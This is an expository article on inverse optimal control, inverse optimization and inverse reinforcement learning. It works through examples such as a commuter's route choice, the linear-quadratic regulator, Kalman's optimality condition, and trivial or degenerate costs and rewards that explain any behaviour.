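# Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning: shared problems and results

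## The inverse problem in control, operations research and machine learning

Inverse optimal control, inverse optimization and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are three names for working out what objective could explain observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is the best possible for that objective. In the ordinary, or forward, problem, an engineer knows what a machine should achieve and how it responds to commands, and computes the best commands. Control theorists took up the inverse problem in the early 1960s, economists and operations researchers had their own versions by the early 1990s, and machine-learning researchers followed at the end of that decade.

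The fields differ more in vocabulary than in substance. Control theorists and operations researchers usually write the objective as a cost that the agent minimizes, while economists and machine-learning researchers write it as a reward that the agent maximizes, which is a cost with its sign reversed. The rule that maps each situation to an action is called a control law in control theory and a policy in machine learning. The system under control is called the plant, and its dynamics determine what happens after each action.

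Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, give the usual reason for inferring an expert's objective instead of copying the expert's behaviour. A copied policy suits only the dynamics under which the expert acted, whereas anyone who has the reward can compute a new policy after the dynamics change. This advantage depends on finding a reward that still leads to the right behaviour under the new dynamics, and observed behaviour rarely provides enough information to identify one.

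### One route, many objectives

A commuter can drive to work on a motorway, which is 30 km long and takes 25 minutes, or on a back road, which is 20 km long and takes 35 minutes. The commuter takes the motorway every morning. Suppose that the cost of a trip to this driver is its time in minutes plus w times its length in kilometres, where w is an unknown weight of zero or more. The motorway then costs 25 + 30w and the back road 35 + 20w, so the motorway is at least as good whenever w is at most 1. The observations fit both a driver who cares only about time (w = 0) and a driver with w = 0.9, and a thousand more mornings of the same choice would not distinguish the two. They also would not rule out a driver who dislikes traffic lights, or one for whom every trip has zero cost and both routes are therefore equally good.

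The difference matters once the roads change. Suppose the council opens a slow road through the town, 10 km long and 40 minutes by car. The driver with w = 0 stays on the motorway. For the driver with w = 0.9, the objective is 49 on the new road and 52 on the motorway, so this driver switches. The two objectives therefore predict different choices on the new network, even though no observation on the old one could distinguish them.

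Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, start from the same situation in a road network. Planners estimate what each stretch of road costs a driver and could compute the least-cost routes from these estimates. But the costs drivers perceive are complex and often differ from the planners' estimates, so it helps to observe some of the routes drivers actually use and correct the estimates accordingly.

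### The inverse linear program

The commuter's choice is a small linear program, a problem of minimizing a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints. The commuter minimizes c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, where x₁ is the number of trips by motorway and x₂ the number by back road, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 (at least one trip), x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. The forward problem is to find the trips given the costs c₁ and c₂. The inverse linear programming problem is to find costs for which a given solution, here x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, is optimal.

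A standard test from linear programming gives all of them. Call a constraint binding if the observed solution meets it with equality. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, write the test as follows: the solution is optimal for a cost vector d exactly when one can attach a non-negative price to each binding constraint so that the constraints' coefficients, multiplied by these prices and added up, equal d. Two constraints bind in the example, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 with a price π and x₂ ≥ 0 with a price λ. The test then requires d₁ = π and d₂ = π + λ, which amounts to

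0 ≤ d₁ ≤ d₂.

Every pair of costs in this wedge explains the commuter's choice, including the pair (0, 0). To choose among them, Ahuja and Orlin define the inverse problem as finding the cost vector d in the wedge that is closest to a prior cost vector c, such as the planners' estimate.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

The commuter chooses once a day, and today's route has no effect on tomorrow's roads. A controller is in a different position, because each action changes the state from which it must act next. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the textbook case. A vector x describes the state of the plant as a deviation from where it should be, for instance an aircraft's error in height and in vertical speed, and a vector u describes the control. The state changes at the rate

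x' = Ax + Bu,

where the matrix A describes how the plant moves if left alone and B how the control acts on it. The cost is

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt,

over all future time, with the superscript T for the transpose. The matrix Q sets the price of deviations and R the price of control effort. Q must be positive semidefinite, so that no deviation ever earns a bonus, and R positive definite, so that every effort costs something.

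To solve the problem, suppose that the least possible cost from state x onward has the form xᵀPx for some symmetric matrix P. Under the best control, the cost incurred at each instant must exactly equal the drop in the remaining cost, and no other control may do better:

0 = min over u of [xᵀQx + uᵀRu + 2xᵀP(Ax + Bu)].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx. The best control is therefore linear in the state, u = −Kx, with the feedback gain

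K = R⁻¹BᵀP.

Putting this u back into the bracket leaves a condition on P alone, the Riccati equation:

AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0.

Under mild conditions on the plant and on Q, the algebraic Riccati equation has exactly one positive semidefinite solution, and the resulting gain steers the state to zero.

For the scalar plant x' = u with cost qx² + ru², the Riccati equation is q − p²/r = 0, so p = √(qr) and the gain is k = p/r = √(q/r). Weights of q = 4 and r = 1 give k = 2.

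In the inverse LQR problem, the observer knows A, B and K and looks for weights Q and R that would produce K. For the small plant, k = 2 requires q/r = 4, so q = 4, r = 1 and q = 40, r = 10 both produce this gain, and the observer can't tell from the gain alone which pair was used. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) allows for this in the discrete-time problem, where a sum replaces the integral. It defines a matrix Q as equivalent to the expert's if solving the LQR problem with Q and the chosen R yields the expert's gain. The aim is to find an equivalent Q, which need not be the expert's own.

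### The Markov decision process

Machine learning usually models sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP), which needs neither linear dynamics nor quadratic costs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability p(s'|s, a) that the next state will be s', and a discount factor between 0 and 1, here written γ. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value. The value function V(s) is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that an agent can obtain from state s, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

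V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s'|s, a) V(s')],

with the sum running over all next states s'. An optimal policy takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. Machine-learning researchers write the quantity in brackets as Q(s, a), the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards; apart from the letter it has nothing in common with the weight matrix Q of the LQR.

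The Bellman equation plays the same part here as the Riccati equation does for the regulator. In both, the best total from now on equals the best combination of an immediate payoff and the best total from the next state. Because γ is below 1, the Bellman equation can be solved by starting with any guess at V, inserting it on the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the only solution.

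Suppose an agent is in a house with a hall and a kitchen, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. Each step in the hall gives a reward of 0, each step in the kitchen gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The optimal policy is to go to the kitchen and stay there. Under this policy, starting in the kitchen is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and starting in the hall is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

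Now reverse the problem: the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities and γ, and looks for the reward. A policy π is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays, in any state. If Vπ is the value of following π, this means that for every state s and every action a,

r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s'|s, π(s)) Vπ(s') ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s'|s, a) Vπ(s').

In the house, all of these inequalities reduce to one: the kitchen's reward is no smaller than the hall's. Rewards of 0 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen satisfy it, as do −5 and 100, or 0 and 0. More observations of the same agent would not narrow the choice, since the policy is already fully known. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch wrote in 2021 that the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour.

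For a fixed policy, Vπ is a linear function of the rewards, so each of these inequalities is linear in the unknown r. Finding a reward for a finite MDP is thus the same kind of problem as finding costs for the commuter, but with more constraints. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) accordingly lists IRL under inverse optimization.

### Soft-optimal behaviour and structural estimation

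So far the agent has always followed its optimal policy, which is a poor description of people. If the commuter takes the back road on just one morning, only w = 1 makes both routes optimal, so an observer who assumes strict optimality must conclude that the commuter is indifferent between them. Economists ran into this problem early, and in 1987 John Rust published a solution that extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. In Rust's model, the reward for each action includes a term that the agent knows and the observer does not, which might reflect a traffic report the agent heard on the radio. The agent still picks the best action every time, but the choices look random to the observer.

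If these hidden terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail) of scale σ, the probability of each action has a simple formula, which Rawat and Rust derive:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a')/σ).

The sum runs over all available actions a'. The maximum in the Bellman equation becomes a smooth maximum, V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). Such behaviour is called soft-optimal, meaning that better actions are exponentially more likely but every action has some chance. As σ shrinks to zero, the agent becomes strictly optimal, and as σ grows, its choice approaches uniformly random. Economists call the formula for the action probabilities multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax.

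Soft-optimal choices carry more information than strictly optimal ones, because their frequencies depend on how much better one action is than another. With σ = 5, the commuter with w = 0, for whom the motorway is better by 10, takes it on about 88% of mornings, while the commuter with w = 0.9, for whom it is better by only 1, takes it on about 55%. This extra information is limited, because only the advantage divided by σ enters the formula. A commuter with w = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 therefore also takes the motorway on about 88% of mornings.

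Machine-learning researchers derived the same formula by adding a bonus to the agent's reward, equal to σ times the entropy of its policy, which measures how random its choices are. Both models give the same choice probabilities, so no one can tell from records of choices which is right, but the agent's motives differ. People in Rust's model respond to things the observer cannot see, whereas those in the entropy model value randomness for its own sake. Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy.

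Economists call this kind of inference structural estimation. It recovers the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour instead of only summarizing the behaviour, typically by finding the reward parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. Its purpose is to predict what people would do under unprecedented conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with so little variation that past data reveal almost nothing about the effects of a lower tax. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed the market equilibrium under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol leaves most Danes better off, raises more revenue and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. Such predictions depend on the estimated preferences, and an objective that fits behaviour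 under the old tax may still give wrong predictions under a new one.

### How the question arose

The inverse problem appeared within a few years of the forward methods. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, the method behind the Bellman equation, in the 1950s. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a ten-page memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy under the constraints of the problem. They found ways to solve some simple cases.

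A year later, Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave the problem its name in control theory. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost and a single control variable, he asked for every performance index under which a given control law is optimal. Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, explains the practical interest. A designer needs a criterion that reflects the system's purpose, but also wants a control law that is light, cheap and simple to build, so it helps to know every criterion for which a convenient law is optimal. The aim is to design a controller, not to infer what an existing agent wants. Control theorists still study Kalman's linear case, as in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025).

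Operations researchers came to the subject through problems of measurement. Burton and Toint asked how to change the costs in a network as little as possible so that certain given paths become the shortest. They had both road traffic and earthquakes in mind. In the earthquake application, the network is a grid of cells of rock, and the cost of a link is the time a seismic wave needs to pass from one cell to the next. Geologists have to reconstruct these times from the waves' arrival at the surface. Ahuja and Orlin extended the question to linear programs in general, asking for the smallest change in costs that makes a given solution optimal. One of their applications sets costs rather than inferring them. A planner looks for the smallest tolls that would make drivers spread over the roads in the way that minimizes total travel cost.

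In machine learning, the inverse problem was from the outset about agents that already have an objective. Russell (1998) proposed inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. As Adams and colleagues summarize it, he asked which reward function an agent is optimizing, given its behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information that reaches it, and a model of its environment. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Russell, presented the first algorithms for computing such a reward for an MDP from observed, optimal behaviour.

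The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of has the same subject as Burton and Toint's work, the costs drivers perceive. Researchers working on Google Maps used 110 million recorded trips to estimate a reward with 360 million parameters for how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Routes recommended using this reward scored 16 to 24% better than the earlier ones on the project's measure of route quality.

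## Costs that can explain any behaviour

Explaining behaviour by an objective can fail in two ways. Sometimes an observer can construct a fitting cost for any behaviour, so finding one is no evidence that the agent optimizes anything. Sometimes a single cost fits every behaviour, as the cost that is zero everywhere does, so an algorithm can return it whatever the data. These failures need different remedies, because excluding the zero cost doesn't stop an observer from tailoring a cost to the behaviour, and a restriction that prevents tailoring may still allow the zero cost.

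### Kalman's condition

Take the scalar plant x' = ax + u with the control law u = −kx and the cost qx² + u², where the weight on effort is fixed at 1. If a is positive, the state runs away from zero when left alone, as a stick balanced on a fingertip does. Under the control law the state changes at the rate (a − k)x, so it returns to zero whenever k is greater than a. The Riccati equation is 2ap − p² + q = 0 and the gain is k = p, which gives the observer the weight on error directly:

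q = k(k − 2a).

For a = 1, a gain of 3 gives q = 3, and a gain of 1.5 gives q = −0.75. The control law with gain 1.5 is stable, since it halves the error every 1.4 units of time. But the only cost in this family that reproduces it has a negative q, which rewards being off target.

This is because a gain of 1.5 leads to more error and more effort than a gain of 2. Starting from x = 1, a gain of k gives a total squared error of 1/(2(k − 1)) and a total squared effort of k²/(2(k − 1)). A gain of 1.5 therefore gives an error of 1 and an effort of 2.25, while a gain of 2 gives an error of 0.5 and an effort of 2. The lower gain uses more effort in total because the error lasts longer. No pair of positive weights on error and effort can make 1.5 the better gain.

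Kalman's 1964 theorem extends this test to plants with any number of state variables and one control variable, and it uses a quantity that engineers can measure. Suppose an engineer cuts the wire that carries the control signal to the plant, and sends an oscillation of size 1 and frequency ω into the plant's side of the cut. The plant's state begins to oscillate, the control law turns the state into a control signal, and this signal arrives at the other side of the cut as −K(iωI − A)⁻¹B, where i is the square root of −1 and I is the identity matrix. The return difference is the signal sent minus the signal that comes back:

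F(ω) = 1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B.

It is a complex number because the returning oscillation can be out of step with the original. Once the engineer reconnects the wire, feedback divides the effect of disturbances at that frequency by the size |F(ω)|.

Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some cost xᵀQx + u² with a positive semidefinite Q exactly when |F(ω)| is at least 1 at every frequency. (The theorem assumes that the control can steer the plant to any state.) One direction follows from the Riccati equation, which implies

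|F(ω)|² = 1 + z\*Qz,

where z = (iωI − A)⁻¹B is the oscillation of the state and the star stands for the conjugate transpose. The last term is the price that Q puts on this oscillation, and a positive semidefinite Q never makes a price negative. For the other direction, if |F(ω)|² − 1 is never negative, one can write it as the squared size of another expression in ω, and the coefficients of that expression supply a suitable Q. In the scalar example the formula becomes |F(ω)|² = 1 + q/(ω² + a²), so the sign of q decides the matter at all frequencies together. With a = 1 and k = 1.5, the return difference at frequency zero has size 0.5, and the law fails the test.

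Engineers often draw K(iωI − A)⁻¹B as a curve in the complex plane, the Nyquist locus, with one point for each frequency. Under the theorem, this curve cannot enter the disc of radius 1 around the point −1. The control theorist Roger Brockett, in *Optimal Linear Systems with Polynomial Performance Measures*, recalls that the result attracted considerable attention partly because it agreed to some extent with engineering practice. A law that passes the test also stays stable if its gain later drifts, as long as the gain stays above half its intended value. On the plant with a = 1, a gain of 3 can fall almost to 1.5 and the system stays stable, but if a gain of 1.5, which fails the test, is halved to 0.75, the state grows without bound.

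The theorem also rules out control laws that look reasonable. For example, a law might control the force on a mass on a frictionless track, pushing it towards a target position while also braking it. If the braking is weak, the mass overshoots. Kalman's condition requires a damping ratio of at least 0.7071, which limits the overshoot to about 4% of the distance to a new target. A controller that overshoots by 10% therefore can't be minimizing any quadratic cost with non-negative weights on state and force.

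### Quadratic costs of any sign

Jameson and Kreindler (1973), in *Inverse Problem of Linear Optimal Control*, asked what happens if Q may be any symmetric matrix. With one control variable, every linear law is then optimal for some quadratic cost. To find one, choose any symmetric matrix P with PB = Kᵀ, which always exists if the control has any effect on the plant, and set Q = KᵀK − AᵀP − PA. Multiplying out, with x' = Ax + Bu, gives

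xᵀQx + u² = (u + Kx)² − d(xᵀPx)/dt.

The last term is the rate at which a function of the state changes. Over the whole run it adds up to x₀ᵀPx₀, where x₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every control that brings the state to zero. The remaining term, (u + Kx)², is zero when the controller follows the observed law u = −Kx and positive otherwise. The apparently ordinary cost xᵀQx + u² is therefore a penalty for departing from that law, plus a term that no stabilizing control can change.

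For a = 1, the law with k = 1.5 is optimal only among controls that return the state to zero. Its cost is u² − 0.75x², so if the controller does nothing, x grows and the total cost falls without limit. Costs with negative weights can also make sense over a limited time. If the run ends at a fixed time and the final state is free, the Riccati equation shows that this cost has a minimum for runs shorter than about 1.1 time units and none for longer ones. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* studies this case in discrete time. It lets Q have any sign and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for the forward problem to have a proper solution.

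Some control theorists objected early on to costs with negative weights. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Rochester, reviewed an example by a researcher named Suga. The plant is again the mass on a track, and the force is minus the sum of position and speed, which gives a damping ratio of 0.5. Suga found several costs for which this law is optimal. If the weights are constant and the force has weight 1, the construction above allows only

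y² + cyv − v² + u²,

where v is the speed and c can be any number. Whatever c is, the controller earns a bonus for speed. Yokoyama called such examples unrealistic, because in practice a designer wants a penalty for errors and would never start from a cost of this kind. Negative weights also turned up in the 1960s when engineers fitted costs to human operators, where nobody could dismiss them as a designer's odd choice.

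With several control variables, dropping the sign condition isn't quite enough. The construction now needs a P with PB = KᵀR, and such a P exists only if the matrix RKB is symmetric, a requirement that Yokoyama credits to Suga. Suppose a point moves in a plane, its velocity is the control (so x' = u), and the law is

u₁ = −x₁ + x₂, u₂ = −x₁ − x₂.

The point spirals in towards zero. Here B is the identity, so RK must be symmetric, which requires the effort weight on u₂ to be the negative of the weight on u₁. No positive definite R satisfies that, so no cost of the form xᵀQx + uᵀRu can explain a spiral, whatever the sign of Q.

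It does have one if the cost may contain products of state and control. For any linear law on any linear plant, the cost

|u + Kx|² = uᵀu + 2uᵀKx + xᵀKᵀKx

is zero along the observed behaviour and positive for every departure from it. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, proved that with such a cross term every linear law that depends only on the current state is optimal. They went further and allowed the cost to depend on derivatives of the control. Every sufficiently smooth linear controller then becomes optimal, including controllers with an internal memory and controllers that also respond to outside signals. At that point, "this linear controller is optimal for a quadratic cost" says nothing about the controller.

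The cost |u + Kx|² also satisfies some of the conditions that control theorists adopted to rule out degenerate answers. Casti, for instance, suggested requiring the cost to be strictly convex in the control, which excludes the zero cost but not |u + Kx|². For the regulator, he used a cost without a cross term, and an errata sheet to his memorandum adds that only solutions with a positive semidefinite Q are interesting.

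Control theorists now ask for a "meaningful" cost. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) defines this for linear plants as the sum of two quadratic costs, one on the state and one on the control, each of which must grow with the square of its argument. *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025) asks for a cost that is zero when state and control are both zero and positive otherwise. Both definitions exclude |u + Kx|², which is zero whenever u = −Kx, however large the state x is.

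Even a meaningful cost may have been constructed to fit an existing control law. The unicycle paper develops a family of control laws for steering a wheeled robot to a given position and heading, with two gains that the designer can set to any positive values. For each choice of gains, it then gives a meaningful cost that the law minimizes and that depends on those gains. This is a sensible way to design controllers, because computing the best law for a cost fixed in advance is practically impossible for nonlinear plants with more than a few state variables. But an observer who recovers one of these costs from the robot's movements has recovered the designer's choice of gains, and the designer may have had no such cost in mind.

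### Rewards that restate the policy

The counterpart of |u + Kx|² in a Markov decision process (MDP) is a reward of 1 for the action the agent was observed to take in each state, and 0 for every other action. The observed policy then earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more. In the earlier example of a house with a hall and a kitchen, a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying makes walking back and forth between the rooms forever the only optimal policy. The same construction works for every deterministic policy in every MDP.

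Soft-optimal behaviour has its own version of the recipe. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) sets the reward equal to the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities,

r(s, a) = log π(a|s),

with the noise scale σ fixed at 1. To check that this works, guess that the value V is zero in every state. Then Q(s, a) is just log π(a|s), the exponentials of Q add up to 1 because they are probabilities, and the smooth maximum is log 1 = 0, which confirms the guess. The choice probabilities that follow from this Q are exactly the observed ones. If the agent in the house moves on 70% of steps and stays on 30%, the reward is −0.36 for moving and −1.20 for staying, in either room.

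The paper calls this solution a "trivial optimum", since no reward can make the recorded choices more likely. It exists for every policy that gives each action some chance, even if the agent doesn't choose softly and its true preferences are unrelated to the logarithms. The maximum-entropy model can therefore fit any complete policy as long as rewards may depend freely on states and actions. The paper uses the trivial solution as a convenient starting point for computing a reward that satisfies a further condition chosen by the analyst.

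The log-policy reward is closely linked to Kreindler and Jameson's 1972 result. Suppose a controller follows u = −Kx but adds normally distributed noise of variance ½ to each control variable. The logarithm of the probability density of its choices is then −|u + Kx|² plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this log-policy reward is Kreindler and Jameson's cost with the sign reversed.

These rewards lack the advantage that Adams and colleagues see in inferring an objective, which is that it can guide behaviour after the dynamics change. Suppose an observer sees a gain of 3 on the plant x' = x + u. The costs 3x² + u² and (u + 3x)² both fit. If the plant changes to x' = 4x + u, the first cost gives a new gain of 4 + √19, or about 8.4, which keeps the state under control. The second still gives a gain of 3, and the state grows without limit. Likewise, a reward of 1 for the old action, or of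 log π(a|s), only encodes the old policy, so that policy remains optimal under any transition probabilities.

### Rewards on states alone

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper by Ng and Russell from 2000, closes this loophole by letting the reward depend only on the state. The agent can then earn nothing by an action except through the states to which it leads. Write R for the vector of rewards, with one entry per state, and P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy. The values of following the policy satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. For any other action a, let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities if the agent takes a in every state. The immediate reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the policy is optimal exactly when its next states are worth at least as much on average as those of every alternative.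 As Juneja (2020) summarizes the result, this means

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry and for every action a.

Apply this to the agent that paces between hall and kitchen. The observed action is always to move and the alternative is always to stay. Multiplying out the matrices leaves two conditions:

(R_kitchen − R_hall)/(1 + γ) ≥ 0 and (R_hall − R_kitchen)/(1 + γ) ≥ 0.

Pacing between the two rooms is optimal only if both rooms have the same reward, and in that case every policy is optimal. The same is true of staying in whichever room the agent starts in. The other two deterministic policies in this house are going to the kitchen and staying there, and going to the hall and staying there. Only these two have an informative explanation, because each is optimal under a reward that does not make every policy optimal.

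An agent that stays where it is may find walking tiresome, and a small cost of moving would explain its behaviour better than indifference between the rooms. Ng and Russell's restriction forbids this explanation because the cost depends on the action. The restriction is also easy to undo by describing the state in more detail. If the state records both the agent's current room and its room one step earlier, a reward of 1 for states in which the two differ depends on the state alone, and it makes pacing uniquely optimal. More generally, an analyst who includes the last state and action in the current state can express any reward for actions as a reward on states. The inequality is therefore a test of a policy only when the description of the state leaves out such information.

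### One cost that fits everything

A cost function that is zero everywhere explains any behaviour without being tailored to it. All behaviour is then equally good, so the observed behaviour is among the best. This holds in every field that studies the inverse problem, and people in most of them have pointed it out.

In a linear program, the zero cost vector can explain any feasible choice, because the test that Ahuja and Orlin use allows the prices on the binding constraints to all be zero. If some constraints are equations, other cost vectors can also explain any feasible choice. For example, suppose a commuter must make exactly one trip, by motorway or by back road. If both roads cost 5, every feasible choice costs 5, so (5, 5) is as uninformative as (0, 0).

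In an MDP, the reward R = 0 satisfies Ng and Russell's inequality for every policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an online summary of their paper, notes that they pointed this out themselves. Juneja adds that any constant reward also satisfies the inequality. Each row of a transition probability matrix sums to 1, so multiplying P_π − P_a by a constant vector gives zero. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of c in every state, every policy has a value of 10c.

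A constant has no effect on which behaviour is optimal here only because the agent in this MDP can't end the process. If the house had a front door through which the agent could leave for good and receive zero reward afterwards, a constant reward of 1 would keep it inside forever, while a constant reward of −1 would make it leave at once. Control problems often have this form. For example, if a task ends when a vehicle reaches its destination, a constant cost of 1 per second makes the objective to arrive as fast as possible. Whether a cost is trivial therefore depends on the task as well as the formula.

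For nonlinear control, Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2016), in *Positivity certificates in optimal control*, make the point that every admissible trajectory is optimal for a cost rate of zero. Their method looks for a cost rate L(x, u) together with a function φ(t, x) that stands for the cost still to come. If the state changes at the rate f(x, u), the two functions must satisfy

L + ∂φ/∂t + ∇φ·f ≥ 0

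for all states, controls and times, with equality along the observed trajectory, and φ must be zero at the destination. Adding up the inequality along any route shows that the route costs at least φ at the starting point. The observed trajectory costs exactly that much, so nothing can beat it. The method certifies that a trajectory is the best of all possible ones without computing any others, which is a considerable strength. But L = 0 and φ = 0 pass the test for any data.

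*On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (Rouot and Lasserre, 2017) describes two less obvious costs that, like the zero cost, can explain any behaviour. The first uses a quantity that the dynamics hold constant. If a robot's state includes the cosine c and the sine s of its heading, then c² + s² = 1 on every possible path, so the cost (c² + s² − 1)² is always zero even though its coefficients are not all zero. The second uses a function ψ of the state that is zero at the destination, and sets the cost equal to the rate at which ψ falls. The total then depends only on the starting point. Similarly, a hiker who pays for each metre of height gained, and gets the money back for each metre lost, pays the same for every route from a given start to a given hut, so every route is optimal. An algorithm that rejects only answers whose coefficients are all zero will accept both costs.

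Fitting methods tend to return the zero cost, because it is usually an exact solution of the equations they use. For the scalar plant with an unknown effort weight r, the conditions for optimality are p = rk and q + rk² + 2p(a − k) = 0. A program that chooses p, q and r to minimize the errors in these equations can set all three to zero, which makes the errors zero too. Kamalapurkar (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time and space*, found this problem in a method for estimating an agent's cost while the agent acts, and avoided it by assuming that one of the effort weights is known.

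The problem is worse when the data are imperfect. Rouot and Lasserre measure how far the observed trajectories fall short of the optimum by a number ε, which is always 0 for the zero cost. If a driver who cares only about time absent-mindedly takes the slow road one morning, the trip is 10 minutes longer than the optimum under the true cost, but it is still optimal under the zero cost. An observer who ranks costs by fit alone would therefore prefer the zero cost to the true one for any agent that ever makes a mistake.

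The soft-optimal model rules out the zero reward. Under that reward, an agent with the same number of actions in each state chooses among them uniformly at random. The commuter would take the motorway on half of all mornings, so a record of 88% is strong evidence against it. But the model can't exclude the reward log π(a|s), which fits the 88% perfectly. By contrast, restricting rewards to states in Ng and Russell's setting excludes rewards tailored to explain pacing but still allows the constant reward.

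### Optimal for which class of costs?

Kalman's theorem is informative because it fixes in advance which kind of cost is allowed, and allowing a different kind can change whether a particular law counts as optimal. Yokoyama allowed the penalty on the state to be any polynomial but kept the penalty on the control quadratic. For a linear law on a linear plant that the control can steer anywhere, a state penalty that is never negative must still be quadratic, so the wider class explains no additional linear laws. For example, a gain of 1.5 on the plant x' = x + u still has no explanation.

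Brockett widened the class in another direction, by also raising the penalty on the control to a higher even power. With a cost of qx⁴ + u⁴, the cost still to come has the form px⁴, and the same calculation as before gives

q = k³(3k − 4a).

For a = 1 and k = 1.5 this is about 1.69. The law that is optimal under a quadratic cost only if error is rewarded is therefore also optimal under a cost that penalises both error and effort, and penalises large efforts much more than small ones. With fourth powers, any gain of at least 4/3 is optimal for some cost of this kind. If the powers can be arbitrarily high, the same is true of every gain above 1, and so of every stable law on this plant.

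Even the wider class of costs excludes some laws for the mass on the track. As the power grows, Brockett's lower limit on the damping ratio falls from 0.7071 towards 0.5, but doesn't reach it. So no non-negative cost of this kind, whatever its power, can explain Suga's law, which has a damping ratio of exactly 0.5. Brockett adds that allowing penalties on the state that aren't polynomials would admit still more laws. The power also affects how robust the controller is, since a law that is optimal for a quadratic cost tolerates the loss of almost half its gain, while one that is optimal for fourth powers is only sure to tolerate the loss of a quarter.

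Whether a controller is optimal depends on which class of costs is allowed. If the class includes |u + Kx|², or rewards for individual actions, the behaviour is always optimal for some member of the class, so finding one does not test the behaviour. If the class is limited to quadratic costs with non-negative weights, or to informative rewards on a fixed set of states, the behaviour may not be optimal for any member. In that case, the agent may have an objective outside the class or may not be optimizing at all.

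Rouot and Lasserre regard it as an open question whether people's walking follows any optimization principle. Their method searches a fixed "dictionary" of costs, such as convex quadratic functions, and reports the smallest shortfall ε that any of them achieves. The method recovered the true cost exactly on four textbook problems where they knew it. If ε stays high, they suggest, the dictionary is probably too small to contain a good cost. For recordings of people walking, however, a high ε could also mean that walkers follow habits and minimize nothing. Enlarging the dictionary can't settle which explanation is right, because a large enough dictionary will contain a cost that fits either way. Justifying a particular dictionary requires other evidence, such as measurements of how much energy muscles use.

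## Different costs that produce the same behaviour

A class of costs may rule out many behaviours and still contain many costs that explain the behaviour it allows. Some of these, such as 4x² + u² and 40x² + 10u² on the plant x' = u, differ only in scale. Others assign high cost to different states, and an observer who picks the wrong one will misdescribe what the agent wants.

Many differences between costs that leave behaviour unchanged arise in the same way in control and in machine learning. For example, a hiker might pay for each metre climbed and get the money back on the way down. This charge adds the same amount to the total for every route between the same two points, so if the hiker also cares about time, the fastest route is still the best. An observer who sees only the route can't tell whether the hiker pays the charge.

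### Adding a boundary term to the regulator's cost

For the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), take any symmetric matrix Y and add the rate of change of xᵀYx to the cost. Since x' = Ax + Bu, this rate is

d(xᵀYx)/dt = xᵀ(AᵀY + YA)x + 2xᵀYBu.

As in Jameson and Kreindler's construction, the extra term adds up to the same total, here −x₀ᵀYx₀, for every control that brings the state to zero. The total depends only on the initial and final states, so the optimal gain stays the same.

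The last part of the formula, 2xᵀYBu, multiplies state by control, and a cost of the form xᵀQx + uᵀRu has no room for such a cross term. But if BᵀY = 0, the cross term vanishes. R then stays as it was, and Q becomes

Q + AᵀY + YA.

The condition BᵀY = 0 means that the control has no immediate effect on xᵀYx, although it can affect xᵀYx later through other parts of the state.

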